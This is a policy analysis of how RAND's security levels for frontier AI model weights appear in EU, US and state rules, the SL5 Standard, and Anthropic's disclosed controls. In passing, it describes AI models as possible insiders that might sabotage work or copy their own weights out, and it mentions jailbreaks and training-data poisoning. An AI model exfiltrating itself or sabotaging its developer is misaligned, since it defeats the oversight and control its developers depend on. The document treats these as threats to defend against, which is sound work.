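A law could make a recommended security level mandatory. The EU came closest to this while drafting its code of practice for AI developers, but the final code mentions RAND's report without requiring any of its levels. California's law on frontier AI lets developers choose their own protections.

### The EU code: from a level to a choice of attacker

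The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The code of practice sets out one way to meet this and other duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is optional because developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code, which went through three drafts before the final text of July 2025.

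The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, dropped a requirement that companies define their risk tiers on a fixed scale comparable across companies. The drafters thought it contradicted the freedom they were giving companies to define tiers in their own way. But they still used RAND's scale in an example of a tier. In that example, a model becomes unacceptably risky if it can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. The developer needs to meet the SL4 security goal before its model reaches that point.

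The drafters added that such security did not yet exist and that they were not endorsing the example's content. Taken literally, the example would have barred a developer from building such a model until someone worked out how to reach SL4.

The third draft probably also set SL3 as a general minimum. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template that draws mainly on that draft, requires security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". METR dropped this minimum from the summary when it rewrote the template in August 2025 to follow the final code.

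Under Commitment 6 of the final code, published by the European Commission, each company instead defines its own "Security Goal". The company names the attackers its protections should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others it expects given what its models can do. Defining security by the attackers to be stopped is also RAND's central idea, but the code doesn't use RAND's levels. RAND places the first two groups in OC3, while the code doesn't specify how capable they are. One company could plan for a criminal gang with a million dollars and another for a lone hacker with a thousand, and both would have named a non-state attacker. The EU's AI Office could object that the second goal is too low for a powerful model, but it would have to make its own case. If the code had set a minimum of SL3, the office could have pointed to RAND's description of the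 attacker.

The code does list controls, and they come from several of RAND's levels:

| Control in the final code | Lowest RAND level with a similar measure |
| --- | --- |
| Login with more than one factor | SL1 |
| Encryption of stored weights with at least 256-bit security | SL2 |
| Background checks on people who could get access to the weights | SL3 |
| Limits on how fast data can leave through an interface | SL3 |
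| Confidential computing, "as appropriate" | SL4 |
| Checks of training data for signs of tampering | None |

A company may replace any of these controls with another that achieves the same objective, much as a shop can under the payment card standard. The list's section on insiders covers AI models as well as people, since models might sabotage the company's work or copy themselves out of its systems. Its measures include running models in isolated environments.

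RAND's name still appears in the rules on reporting. Before a company puts a model on the market, it must write a report that explains, among other things, how its security measures meet its goal. The explanation must cover how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". The clause names no other guidance, but a company can still meet this requirement by explaining why it follows RAND only loosely.

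It is unclear why the drafters removed the levels. Some companies or their representatives were unhappy with the third draft as a whole. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of it overly complex, inflexible and out of step with what the industry was ready to implement. That criticism could apply to a requirement for SL4, but it is too broad to explain the removal.

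### Who judges security under the code

The AI Office receives each company's report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The company can send the report through a secure channel and keep it confidential, so it can describe its defences without helping thieves. For its most capable models, the company normally has to update the report at least every six months.

The regulator still depends heavily on the company's own account of its security. The code calls for independent outside reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate, so a company with a strong security team may be able to check its own work. It also calls for frequent simulated attacks, but only "as appropriate". Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order its recall, but the code gives it no method for deciding whether a company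 could stop the attackers that the company has named.

The commitment does not cover models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little from stealing one. A company's duty to protect a model can therefore end when someone else releases a better open model.

### METR's template: the same capability at two levels

METR wrote its template from the point of view of an imaginary developer and put it in the public domain, so any company can copy it. METR does not present it as an ideal policy. The first version sets RAND's SL3 as the level the company should reach before developing a model that could guide non-experts through making chemical or biological weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. It sets "SL4+" for a model that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress or replaces junior researchers at a fraction of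 their cost. METR notes that the measures for SL4+ had not yet been developed, although RAND had outlined them.

For cyberattacks, the template requires a lower security level than the draft code it was based on. It requires SL3, while the Commission's example requires SL4. The threshold is nearly the same in both: a model that can carry out the kind of attacks states mount, for no more than human experts would cost.

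Both views have some merit. A leading state already has skilled hackers, so it would gain less from stealing such a model than a criminal gang would, which favours SL3. But a state could run thousands of copies at once, and it might prefer attacks that are hard to trace to its own staff. RAND's scale makes the disagreement clear but can't settle it, because RAND defined levels of protection without saying how dangerous a model must be to need each one.

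In the August 2025 version, METR made the cyber threshold more measurable. A model reaches it when it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The template still requires SL3 for that tier, but METR adds that the code does not prescribe these tiers and that developers are free to choose others. Within a few months, SL3 had gone from a minimum for every model the template covered to an option for some of them.

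### California: a company's own words become enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. This requirement is broader than RAND's scale, which measures protection against theft only.

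SB 53 doesn't name a RAND level or set a minimum. It requires a company's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". METR quotes this clause in the November 2025 version of its template. A company could cite RAND's levels as one of those practices, but the law doesn't require it to.

The developer therefore decides how much security is enough, and the state can hold the developer to its written commitments. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose a company promised SL3 for all its models in its framework but let hundreds of employees copy the weights to ordinary servers. The attorney general would have a good case, because RAND's benchmark for SL3 rules this out and no reasonable reading of the SL3 goal would allow it. If the framework only recommended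 SL3 to the industry, as Google's does for some models, the attorney general would have much less to enforce.

If a law enforces whatever companies promise, a developer that firmly promises to reach a named level risks a penalty it could mostly avoid by describing its security practices vaguely. Such a law may encourage companies to promise less, unless it also sets a minimum.

Illinois signed its own frontier AI law, the AI Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. In Congress, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would also require developers to publish a framework that covers the cybersecurity of their weights. They would have to review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that these duties closely track the state laws.

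### The federal order: a secret scale for a different thing

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued in June 2026, sets up a common test of models' abilities rather than developers' security. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies are to build a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattacks. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access to the model before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

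The order describes all this as voluntary. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake, and it proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. It also notes that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A security level would be an obvious criterion, since these partners handle the most advanced models before anyone else.

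Outsiders can't tell whether the government asks anything about weights in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House completed its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it a month later. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system and noted that it was still unclear which models it covered. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors have to assess the security of weights, they will need some measure of what is adequate.

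Congress could write a security standard or have an agency write one. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. An earlier bipartisan bill addressed security more directly. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Aims to Strengthen US National Security Around AI* (2025) reported that it would require the NSA to build a security framework for sensitive AI systems, which would be a government alternative to RAND's scale.

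### SL5 as a building specification

The most ambitious proposal for using the levels comes from Nevo, the scale's lead author, who wants the US government to spend two to three years making SL5 possible, with the National Security Council and the White House science office in charge. He wants the tools ready so that the country can protect a model quickly if it turns out to matter for national security, but he does not propose that companies operate at SL5 straight away.

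Existing agencies would do much of the work. The NSA would help developers analyse their code for weaknesses, and DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software without changing what it does. The Commerce Department would trace AI hardware and software through the supply chain, including shipping routes where someone could tamper with a chip. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with undisclosed flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' login details, methods that ordinary security firms cannot fully imitate.

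The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and whether it could convert an existing site. It would then build small pilots that can run models but not train them from scratch. The pilots could also house models whose importance became clear only after training. Finally, the government would build full-scale centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

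Nevo argues that the market won't do this alone. If a foreign state hides a back door in an AI system for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. He adds that building the tools does not in itself slow AI development. That is true, but moving a model into an SL5 facility would impose all the restrictions that made SL5 unpopular with RAND's experts. His plan postpones the argument about whether to accept those restrictions until there is something to deploy.

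RAND's scale works better as a specification for a building the government commissions than as a legal duty. As the customer, the government could fill in the vague parts of SL5 during design, inspect the finished building and have its own hackers attack it. It could also use secret knowledge about foreign states that it would never put in a public regulation.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) similarly argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

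### Is there really no common measuring stick?

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper that circulated in Washington in November, claims, without mentioning RAND, that AI has "no common measuring stick". It compares AI with nuclear facilities, which the US government sorts into hazard categories with required safeguards for each. It argues that AI has no agreed way to identify a dangerous model and no agreed safeguards for each level of risk, so a handful of companies write their own.

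The omission weakens the claim less than one might expect, because companies, the EU's drafters and METR have all used RAND's scale to measure safeguards. But biosafety levels, another of the paper's models, work because an authority also matches germs to levels, so a laboratory can look up the containment a particular virus needs. For AI, the companies do the matching themselves, and their choices can differ. Google and Anthropic, for example, recommend different levels for automated research.

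The paper proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several security and health agencies publish hazard levels within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. Six months is a tight deadline because the agencies would have to settle questions that experts still dispute. They could save time by using RAND's levels for protection and concentrating on the hazards.

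### Whether a law should name the scale

A law that requires only "adequate" security leaves its enforcers to decide what counts as adequate, which is the hardest question. Naming SL3 would at least tell companies, regulators and judges which attackers to consider. It would also stop a company from protecting its models only against a weak attacker of its own choosing. Companies would have to improve their security as the attackers became more capable, which a fixed list of controls would not require.

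Violations of rules based on the levels can be hard to prove. SL3 means only that a system can "likely" stop a criminal gang, so a company fined after a theft could reply that it was unlucky, and the regulator would struggle to refute this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar problem in an OpenAI blueprint for federal law: its most important requirements, including outside audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist".

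A law that refers to the 2024 report keeps the same requirements even as RAND's understanding improves, while one that refers to the levels as RAND may revise them lets a private organisation change the requirements without a vote. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that the government, not AI companies, should set binding standards. RAND is not an AI company, but more than half the experts it interviewed worked or had worked for one, so relying on RAND would at best partly address that concern.

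Legislators could use part of the scale by defining the attacker in the law itself, borrowing RAND's description of OC3, and having a public agency write and update the controls and tests, perhaps from the detailed standards NIST is working on. The EU's final code already has companies name an attacker and explain their defences to a regulator. It doesn't set a minimum attacker that companies must defend against at each level of danger, but the drafters could add one without mentioning RAND. The case for waiting is stronger for SL4 and SL5, because requiring a level that nobody knows how to reach would in effect ban the models that need it. A legislature that wants such a ban should debate it openly rather than enact it through a reference to a security report.

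## Turning the levels into requirements that can be tested

A regulator could not test for SL5 by staging the attack that defines it, because RAND's top class of attacker has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Even if someone funded such an attack, its failure would show only that one operation had failed. Smaller simulated attacks are good at finding weaknesses, but withstanding a $1 million attack does not show that a developer could withstand a $1 billion one.

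An assessor can check facts about a system, such as how much data a cable can carry or whether a room has windows. To make a security goal testable, somebody has to break it down into controls specific enough to pass or fail. The people who write the controls have to make the hard judgement of whether a developer with all of them could stop the attacker, and the assessor later checks only whether the controls are in place. RAND's 2024 benchmarks provided some of the detail needed for testing, though many of their figures were only examples.

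### The SL5 Standard and the catalogue behind it

The most detailed published attempt is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Lisa Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began a year earlier. Thiergart leads the task force with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosts it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the institute, describes about 50 participants. By the time the standard came out, the technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators.

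The contributors thanked in the standard include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Some of them, like some of RAND's experts, work for companies that would have to pay for the measures.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to operate at that level now.

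Thiergart and colleagues wrote their controls as an overlay, a set of additions and changes to an existing catalogue, NIST's SP 800-53. US federal agencies use this catalogue for their information systems, and other organisations can adopt it voluntarily. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, a vendor's guide, counts 1,014 controls and enhancements in 20 families, such as access control and personnel security.

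Many of NIST's controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. One control calls for access control vestibules, small spaces between two interlocking doors, at locations the organisation chooses. The SL5 Standard specifies every entrance to and exit from the protected area, so an assessor can check each one for a vestibule.

Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for the overlay. High-security organisations already trust the catalogue, those that use it can adopt the additions easily, and the format makes clear what is new for SL5. An overlay also saves work on testing, because a companion NIST publication sets out the evidence an assessor should examine for each catalogue control. The task force has not yet written equivalent procedures for its own additions.

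Version 0.1 contains only 43 controls, from ten families, because it covers just what a developer has to start years in advance, mainly buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Later versions are supposed to add most of the controls from existing high-security rules, including the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6 for cloud services that handle classified information. A developer with all 43 controls would therefore still be some way from SL5.

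AI chips show why the task force started with the items that take a long time. A developer can influence a chip's security features only while the manufacturer is still designing it. Thiergart and colleagues want a chip to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer it sits in. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on that computer's main processor to keep their memory isolated, and commercial chip security generally doesn't cover physical attacks.

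### A sealed zone inside a sealed network

The standard's design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The developer trains models on it and uses them internally. The network may span several sites, including offices, joined by encrypted links.

The weights stay in Weight Enclaves, which are smaller zones within this network, each at a single site. Any work that needs the weights themselves, such as training a model or studying its internals, happens there. An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers may not use interactive coding tools inside it, so they can't type a command, look at the result and try another. AI models that write and run their own experiments do so outside the enclave, on confined machines with limited privileges.

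In 2024, RAND considered the need to serve customers the main obstacle to SL5. The task force avoids much of this problem by designing the standard primarily for a developer that is close to fully automating its AI research, and whose best model may be worth more inside the company than as a product. A developer that also wanted to sell access to that model could not do so from the SL5 network.

All the network's equipment sits in rooms built to an adapted version of ICD 705, the US rules for places where people handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, and so are windows unless safety rules require them. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times.

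Several of these rules include figures an engineer can measure. The racks in an enclave must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Traffic on each link between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Both devices must be validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3.

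### From "prevent theft" to a number

NIST's control on exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, requires an organisation to prevent it and to test its defences at intervals the organisation chooses. This requirement is hardly more precise than SL5 itself. Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it applies even if nobody notices the theft.

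The time needed to copy a model's weights is their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. If the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, a thief with a connection of 1 gigabit per second could copy them in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, copying them would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

An assessor can test the lower limit, 1 megabit per second, by sending data out of the enclave as fast as possible for an hour. If more than 450 megabytes arrive, the control has failed. The assessor also has to find every connection, because ten of them at 1 megabit per second would cut the 93 days to about nine. Two competent assessors should still get the same answer, which nobody could expect if they had to judge whether the developer would plausibly stop an attack by a leading state.

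Choosing the limit still takes judgement. A thief who needs only a tenth of a one-terabyte model, as RAND advises developers to assume, could finish in about nine days at 1 megabit per second. A leading state can also wait, and over two years a connection at that speed could carry almost eight terabytes. To make stealing a tenth of the model take a year, the developer would have to lower the limit to about 25 kilobits per second. It might accept a shorter time if it expected the model to be outdated by then, or if it trusted its monitoring to catch the thief sooner.

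A lower limit leaves less room for legitimate work. The last column of the table assumes that an AI agent in the enclave writes 50 words per second, that each word takes six bytes, and that all the text has to leave the enclave.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes | Agents whose text fits through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | About 417,000 |
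| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | About 417 |
| 25 kilobits per second | 10 years | 1 year | About 10 |

A developer that automates its research may want to run many thousands of agents, so the limits that offer real protection would seriously constrain it. Compressing the text would help somewhat. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping more of the work inside the enclave. The developer could discard the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out an answer, or combine many results into one. It could also have the model send out only a general plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out. Each option reduces the data sent out but gives the researchers less to examine.

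The limit would disrupt training across several sites most. The sites must keep exchanging model updates, and a single one-terabyte update would take 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The standard requires developers to move anything too large for the limit on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate about carrying updates between sites once a day and acknowledge that such training may be infeasible. The requirement conflicts with current practice. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes how Microsoft links distant data centres by dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together in near real time.

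The limit also works only if the weights are much larger than the output people need. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and call for other controls where it doesn't hold. A small, highly capable model would be harder to protect this way than a huge one.

Version 0.1 sets no figure for the limit and lists the threshold as an open question. Each developer chooses its own, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. RAND's 2024 example for SL5, up to 50 gigabytes a month, equals a steady 154 kilobits per second. At that rate, transferring a terabyte takes 20 months and transferring 100 gigabytes takes two. Without an agreed figure, an assessor can confirm that a developer's limit works but not that it is low enough for SL5.

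### Where the standard still states a goal

Other controls also lack figures. The task force fills in blanks in 19 of its 43 controls. The other 24 either have no blanks or leave the values to the developer, so two developers could follow the same control and end up with different protection. Ten controls on suppliers mostly refer the reader to another NIST publication.

For some controls, the task force doesn't know whether any private company could do enough. Developers have to vet their staff with a form modelled on the one used for US government clearances, but they can consult only sources that are legally open to private companies. Thiergart and colleagues say that government involvement may be necessary. They are also unsure how to screen people who are not US citizens, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring they want.

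Screening incoming data is even harder. Outside training data or code may contain hidden content designed to corrupt a model, so the standard requires developers to quarantine all external data until they have checked it. No method reliably catches such content from a sophisticated attacker. An assessor could verify that the quarantine exists and measure how many known attacks the screening catches, but a good score would be weak evidence that it can catch new ones. The standard also calls for developers to invest in detection research, which is sensible but hard to use as a pass-or-fail requirement.

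The third big question is whether encryption can protect long-distance links against a leading state. If it can, the task force might relax its rule against connecting enclaves directly, which would make training across sites easier. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time. The building rules aren't fully settled either, because the company's own security chief or site manager certifies the building, and the task force asks whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

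The standard also doesn't match RAND's scale exactly. Its SL5 is more demanding in scope, because the task force wants to protect research, software, and the models' inputs and outputs as well as the weights, against sabotage as well as theft. But it is more lenient about rescreening people in the most sensitive positions. The SL5 Standard requires this every 13 months, so a developer could follow it and still miss RAND's benchmark for SL3, which is every six months. The SL5 Standard does add intensive monitoring between screenings.

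### Standards on the way from RAND and NIST

Other groups besides the task force were also turning the levels into requirements. The agenda for a NIST workshop on AI data centre security on 22 and 23 July included several of the efforts (NIST, 2026). Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay. Jair Aguirre of RAND gave a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard", and Bennett Tomlinson of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) presented a framework for an AI data centre security standard. On the second day, Luis Cosio of the task force introduced AI705, an overlay that adapts the government's building rules to AI data centres. The standard had suggested in March that those rules might need updating.

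By early December 2026, neither RAND's SL3 standard nor CAISI's framework appeared to be public. The SL3 standard could matter to more companies than the SL5 standard, since SL3 is much easier to reach. But outsiders can't tell from the title of a talk whether RAND has kept its 2024 list, replaced the examples with firm figures or added a test method. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, from October 2026.

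NIST published the related draft by Guo and Tomlinson four days after the workshop and took comments on it until 25 September. Yang Guo works in NIST's computer security division and Tomlinson in CAISI. IAPS had proposed a similar arrangement, in which that division would write a standard with CAISI and other agencies.

The draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, not a standard that a developer could comply with. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay, and look for new weaknesses. They cover only the computing environment. A separate effort covers buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff, and a framework for the whole data centre is still in progress. They conclude that AI data centres lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices.

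NIST published its threat analysis for supercomputers in 2024 and the overlay in 2026. At the same pace, an overlay for AI data centres would arrive in about 2028, when the task force wants developers to be nearly ready for SL5. NIST could move faster, since it can reuse much of the earlier work.

Some companies are already developing their own checks. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in September on OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, which overlaps with the SL5 Standard's requirement that a chip prove its identity before it receives sensitive data. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than proof from real chips, so it shows how the checks could work but not whether existing hardware would pass them.

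### Whether the efforts agree

The groups largely agree on the method. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, compared widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. None of the standards was designed for AI training, but many of their controls still apply. The foundation recommends adding overlays to existing standards, starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems. The task force chose the same approach independently, or at least at about the same time, and NIST intends to build on its supercomputer overlay.

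The analysis also gives checkpoints as an example of what general standards miss. These are snapshots that a developer saves regularly during a long training run so that it can restart after a failure. Each one is also a portable copy of the model. Existing standards don't sufficiently cover access to these copies or protection against tampering, so a company could pass an ordinary audit while leaving a nearly finished model poorly guarded.

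There is less agreement about monitoring. Guo and Tomlinson want automated, real-time logging wherever data moves, without slowing the machines down. The foundation warns that familiar monitoring tools may not be able to handle the volume of traffic inside a training cluster. The SL5 Standard also requires monitoring, but relies on a physical limit on transfer speed at the edge of the enclave if monitoring fails. This seems safer against a state attacker, since a speed limit is easier to verify than a system that must recognise every suspicious transfer, but it also restricts researchers the most.

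RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* makes a similar trade-off. It describes purpose-built centres with few features that run finished models, with mathematical proofs for critical components, and finds that developers could build them today with proven technology. The SL5 Standard, which also has to support training and research, needs chips that do not yet exist. RAND's design has fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

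The efforts have not settled on a common set of levels. Guo and Tomlinson mention spies and state-sponsored attackers, and note that some high-security centres can limit how fast data leaves, but they don't set different levels of protection for different attackers. They cite neither RAND's report nor the SL5 Standard. A developer could eventually face a NIST standard without levels, a RAND standard for SL3 and a task force standard for SL5, each with its own scope.

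No talk on the workshop's agenda was about a standard for SL4, the level that both Google and Anthropic recommend for fully automated AI research. The task force considers a developer close to that point its main user for SL5. Companies at that point therefore have a draft standard for SL5, only the title of a standard for a lower level, and only RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL4.

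## What developers say they have reached, and the evidence

A company can't yet pass a formal assessment for a RAND level, because nobody has published a finished standard for any of the levels. The public has to rely on companies' descriptions of their own defences, the evidence some of them publish, and estimates by outsiders.

### Who claims a RAND level

No leading developer claims in its safety framework to have reached a RAND level. Google comes closest to doing so, but it only recommends levels for the whole field. Anthropic does the same with SL4.

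xAI and Amazon describe defences they already have, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta mainly set out how they will protect models that reach a given level of risk. An outsider learns from such plans what the three companies intend, and much less about how secure their servers are today.

Outsiders have mostly judged the industry as a group. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article about the models that companies use internally, puts the security of frontier developers at roughly SL3, enough to disrupt criminal gangs and insiders but not states. The companies may differ a lot, which a single figure can't show. AI Lab Watch gave a lower estimate specifically for OpenAI in 2025, but based it on the company's own vague description rather than an inspection.

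Anthropic has the best-documented claim, which also makes it the easiest to criticise.

### Anthropic's claim of May 2025

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it was applying its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security measures meant to protect the weights from non-state attackers. The main ones were limits on how fast data can leave its systems, control over the software on employees' computers, a set procedure for making changes, and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions.

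When Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, it had not established that the model needed them, but it couldn't rule this out. It also wanted practice before a model definitely required them. It reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, and said its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

Half of ASL-3 concerns misuse by customers. Outsiders can test this half more easily than the security half, because anyone with an account can try a jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing a request that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers paid by Anthropic found a small number of jailbreaks that might work, and Anthropic identified fixes. Only people to whom Anthropic gives access to its internal systems can properly test how well it guards the weights, so the public depends much more on Anthropic's own judgement for the security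 half.

Anthropic had also just narrowed its assessment by removing sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 covers. An engineer who can book time on a training cluster would probably count as a sophisticated insider. ASL-3 still covers basic insiders, who can't access the systems that process the weights. An office manager would probably be a basic insider.

This exclusion alone keeps the ASL-3 claim short of SL3. Anthropic has defences against sophisticated insiders, such as a two-person rule, which is useful mainly against someone already inside. But it has not claimed that these defences would be enough.

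Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, seemed to change this. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read it as requiring protection against insider threats, and noted that Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against everyone up to and including the chief executive. The requirement may have covered only basic insiders, since Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders six months later.

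### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Many of the people who could reach Claude's weights may not work for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company's models run on its own service and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop their own AI models. Versions for the US government run in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work. RAND's levels cover copies on other organisations' premises, so a developer's level depends partly on how well these companies protect their copies.

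On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a critic asked whether ASL-3 protects the weights from people at the cloud companies. The reply from Anthropic's side was that this threat was out of scope, and that the May 2025 update made this clear. People at a cloud company with authorised access count as sophisticated insiders, whoever employs them.

The critic argued that most readers would take the policy's phrase "internal employees" to mean Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors. The critic had asked several people, and none thought it reasonable to call employees of a data centre company "insiders". When the critic gave the policy to Google's Gemini model, it also interpreted "insiders" as internal employees.

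Anthropic's other exclusions didn't seem to cover cloud companies either. ASL-3 excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks from zero-days. A cloud company wouldn't need a new attack, because it already runs the machines. The critic also doubted that the list could stay at about ten if it included companies as capable as Amazon and Google.

The reply apparently meant that a senior executive at Microsoft or Google could copy Claude's weights to a personal computer and study the model's architecture without Anthropic counting it as a security incident, which the critic found hard to accept. The critic estimated that hundreds of people had both the opportunity and a motive to get at the weights, and that some of them worked for rivals. The critic accepted that a cloud company needs some access, but thought Anthropic should still treat it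 as a breach if someone used that access to work on the weights without extensive logging.

Anthropic's definition makes sense in one respect, since the danger an insider poses depends on their access, not on who employs them. RAND also defines insiders by access.

The dispute affects whether Anthropic kept its promise, but not how safe the weights are. If cloud staff count as insiders, the promise doesn't cover those with access, and Anthropic may well have kept it. If they count as outsiders, the promise covers a corporate spy employed by the company that runs the servers, and is much harder to keep. To meet RAND's definition of SL3, Anthropic would have to stop that spy in either case.

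### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic now describes its security in regular risk reports. The February report has an appendix on weight security, which gives an overview and lists notable controls. Anthropic redacted the entire preceding appendix. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the next report to 14 August and notes that it covers events up to 15 July. That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), treats weight security as a barrier to outside thieves and as one of the defences against Anthropic's own models, which might try to copy themselves out.

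*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, summarises the part of the report on model weights. Anthropic aims its ASL-3 protections at criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new combinations of zero-days are out of scope. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop these attackers.

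Anthropic lists ten controls. Seven of them roughly match measures in RAND's benchmarks:

| Control that Anthropic lists | Lowest RAND level with a similar measure |
| --- | --- |
| Physical security keys for logging in | SL2 |
| No privileged actions from unapproved network locations | SL2 |
| Limits on how fast data can leave | SL3 |
| Two people must approve access to the weights | SL3 |
| Restrictions on where cloud storage can be | SL3 |
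| Central monitoring that looks for unusual activity | SL3 |
| Only approved programs may run | SL4 |

The other three are authorisation of each device, a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts, and a network split into separate segments. Judging by the list, the company seems to be mostly at SL3 and to have started on SL4. But the list omits the controls' settings, such as how much data may leave per second, which can matter more.

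Anthropic also attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but redacted the caveats and did not say which six controls they apply to. The redaction is understandable because the caveats could help a thief, but it means other readers cannot rely on any particular control. If the caveats were distributed at random, the chance that neither the data limit nor the two-person rule has one would be about 13%.

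Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security is uneven, which gives attackers more places to try. AI also improves attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences. And as Anthropic checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes a relatively more attractive way to get an unrestricted model.

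The thezvi blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3", while Anthropic has an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model it offers to selected partners. The ASL-3 label has stayed the same since May 2025, but a thief would now get a much better model, so stronger attackers have more reason to try to steal it.

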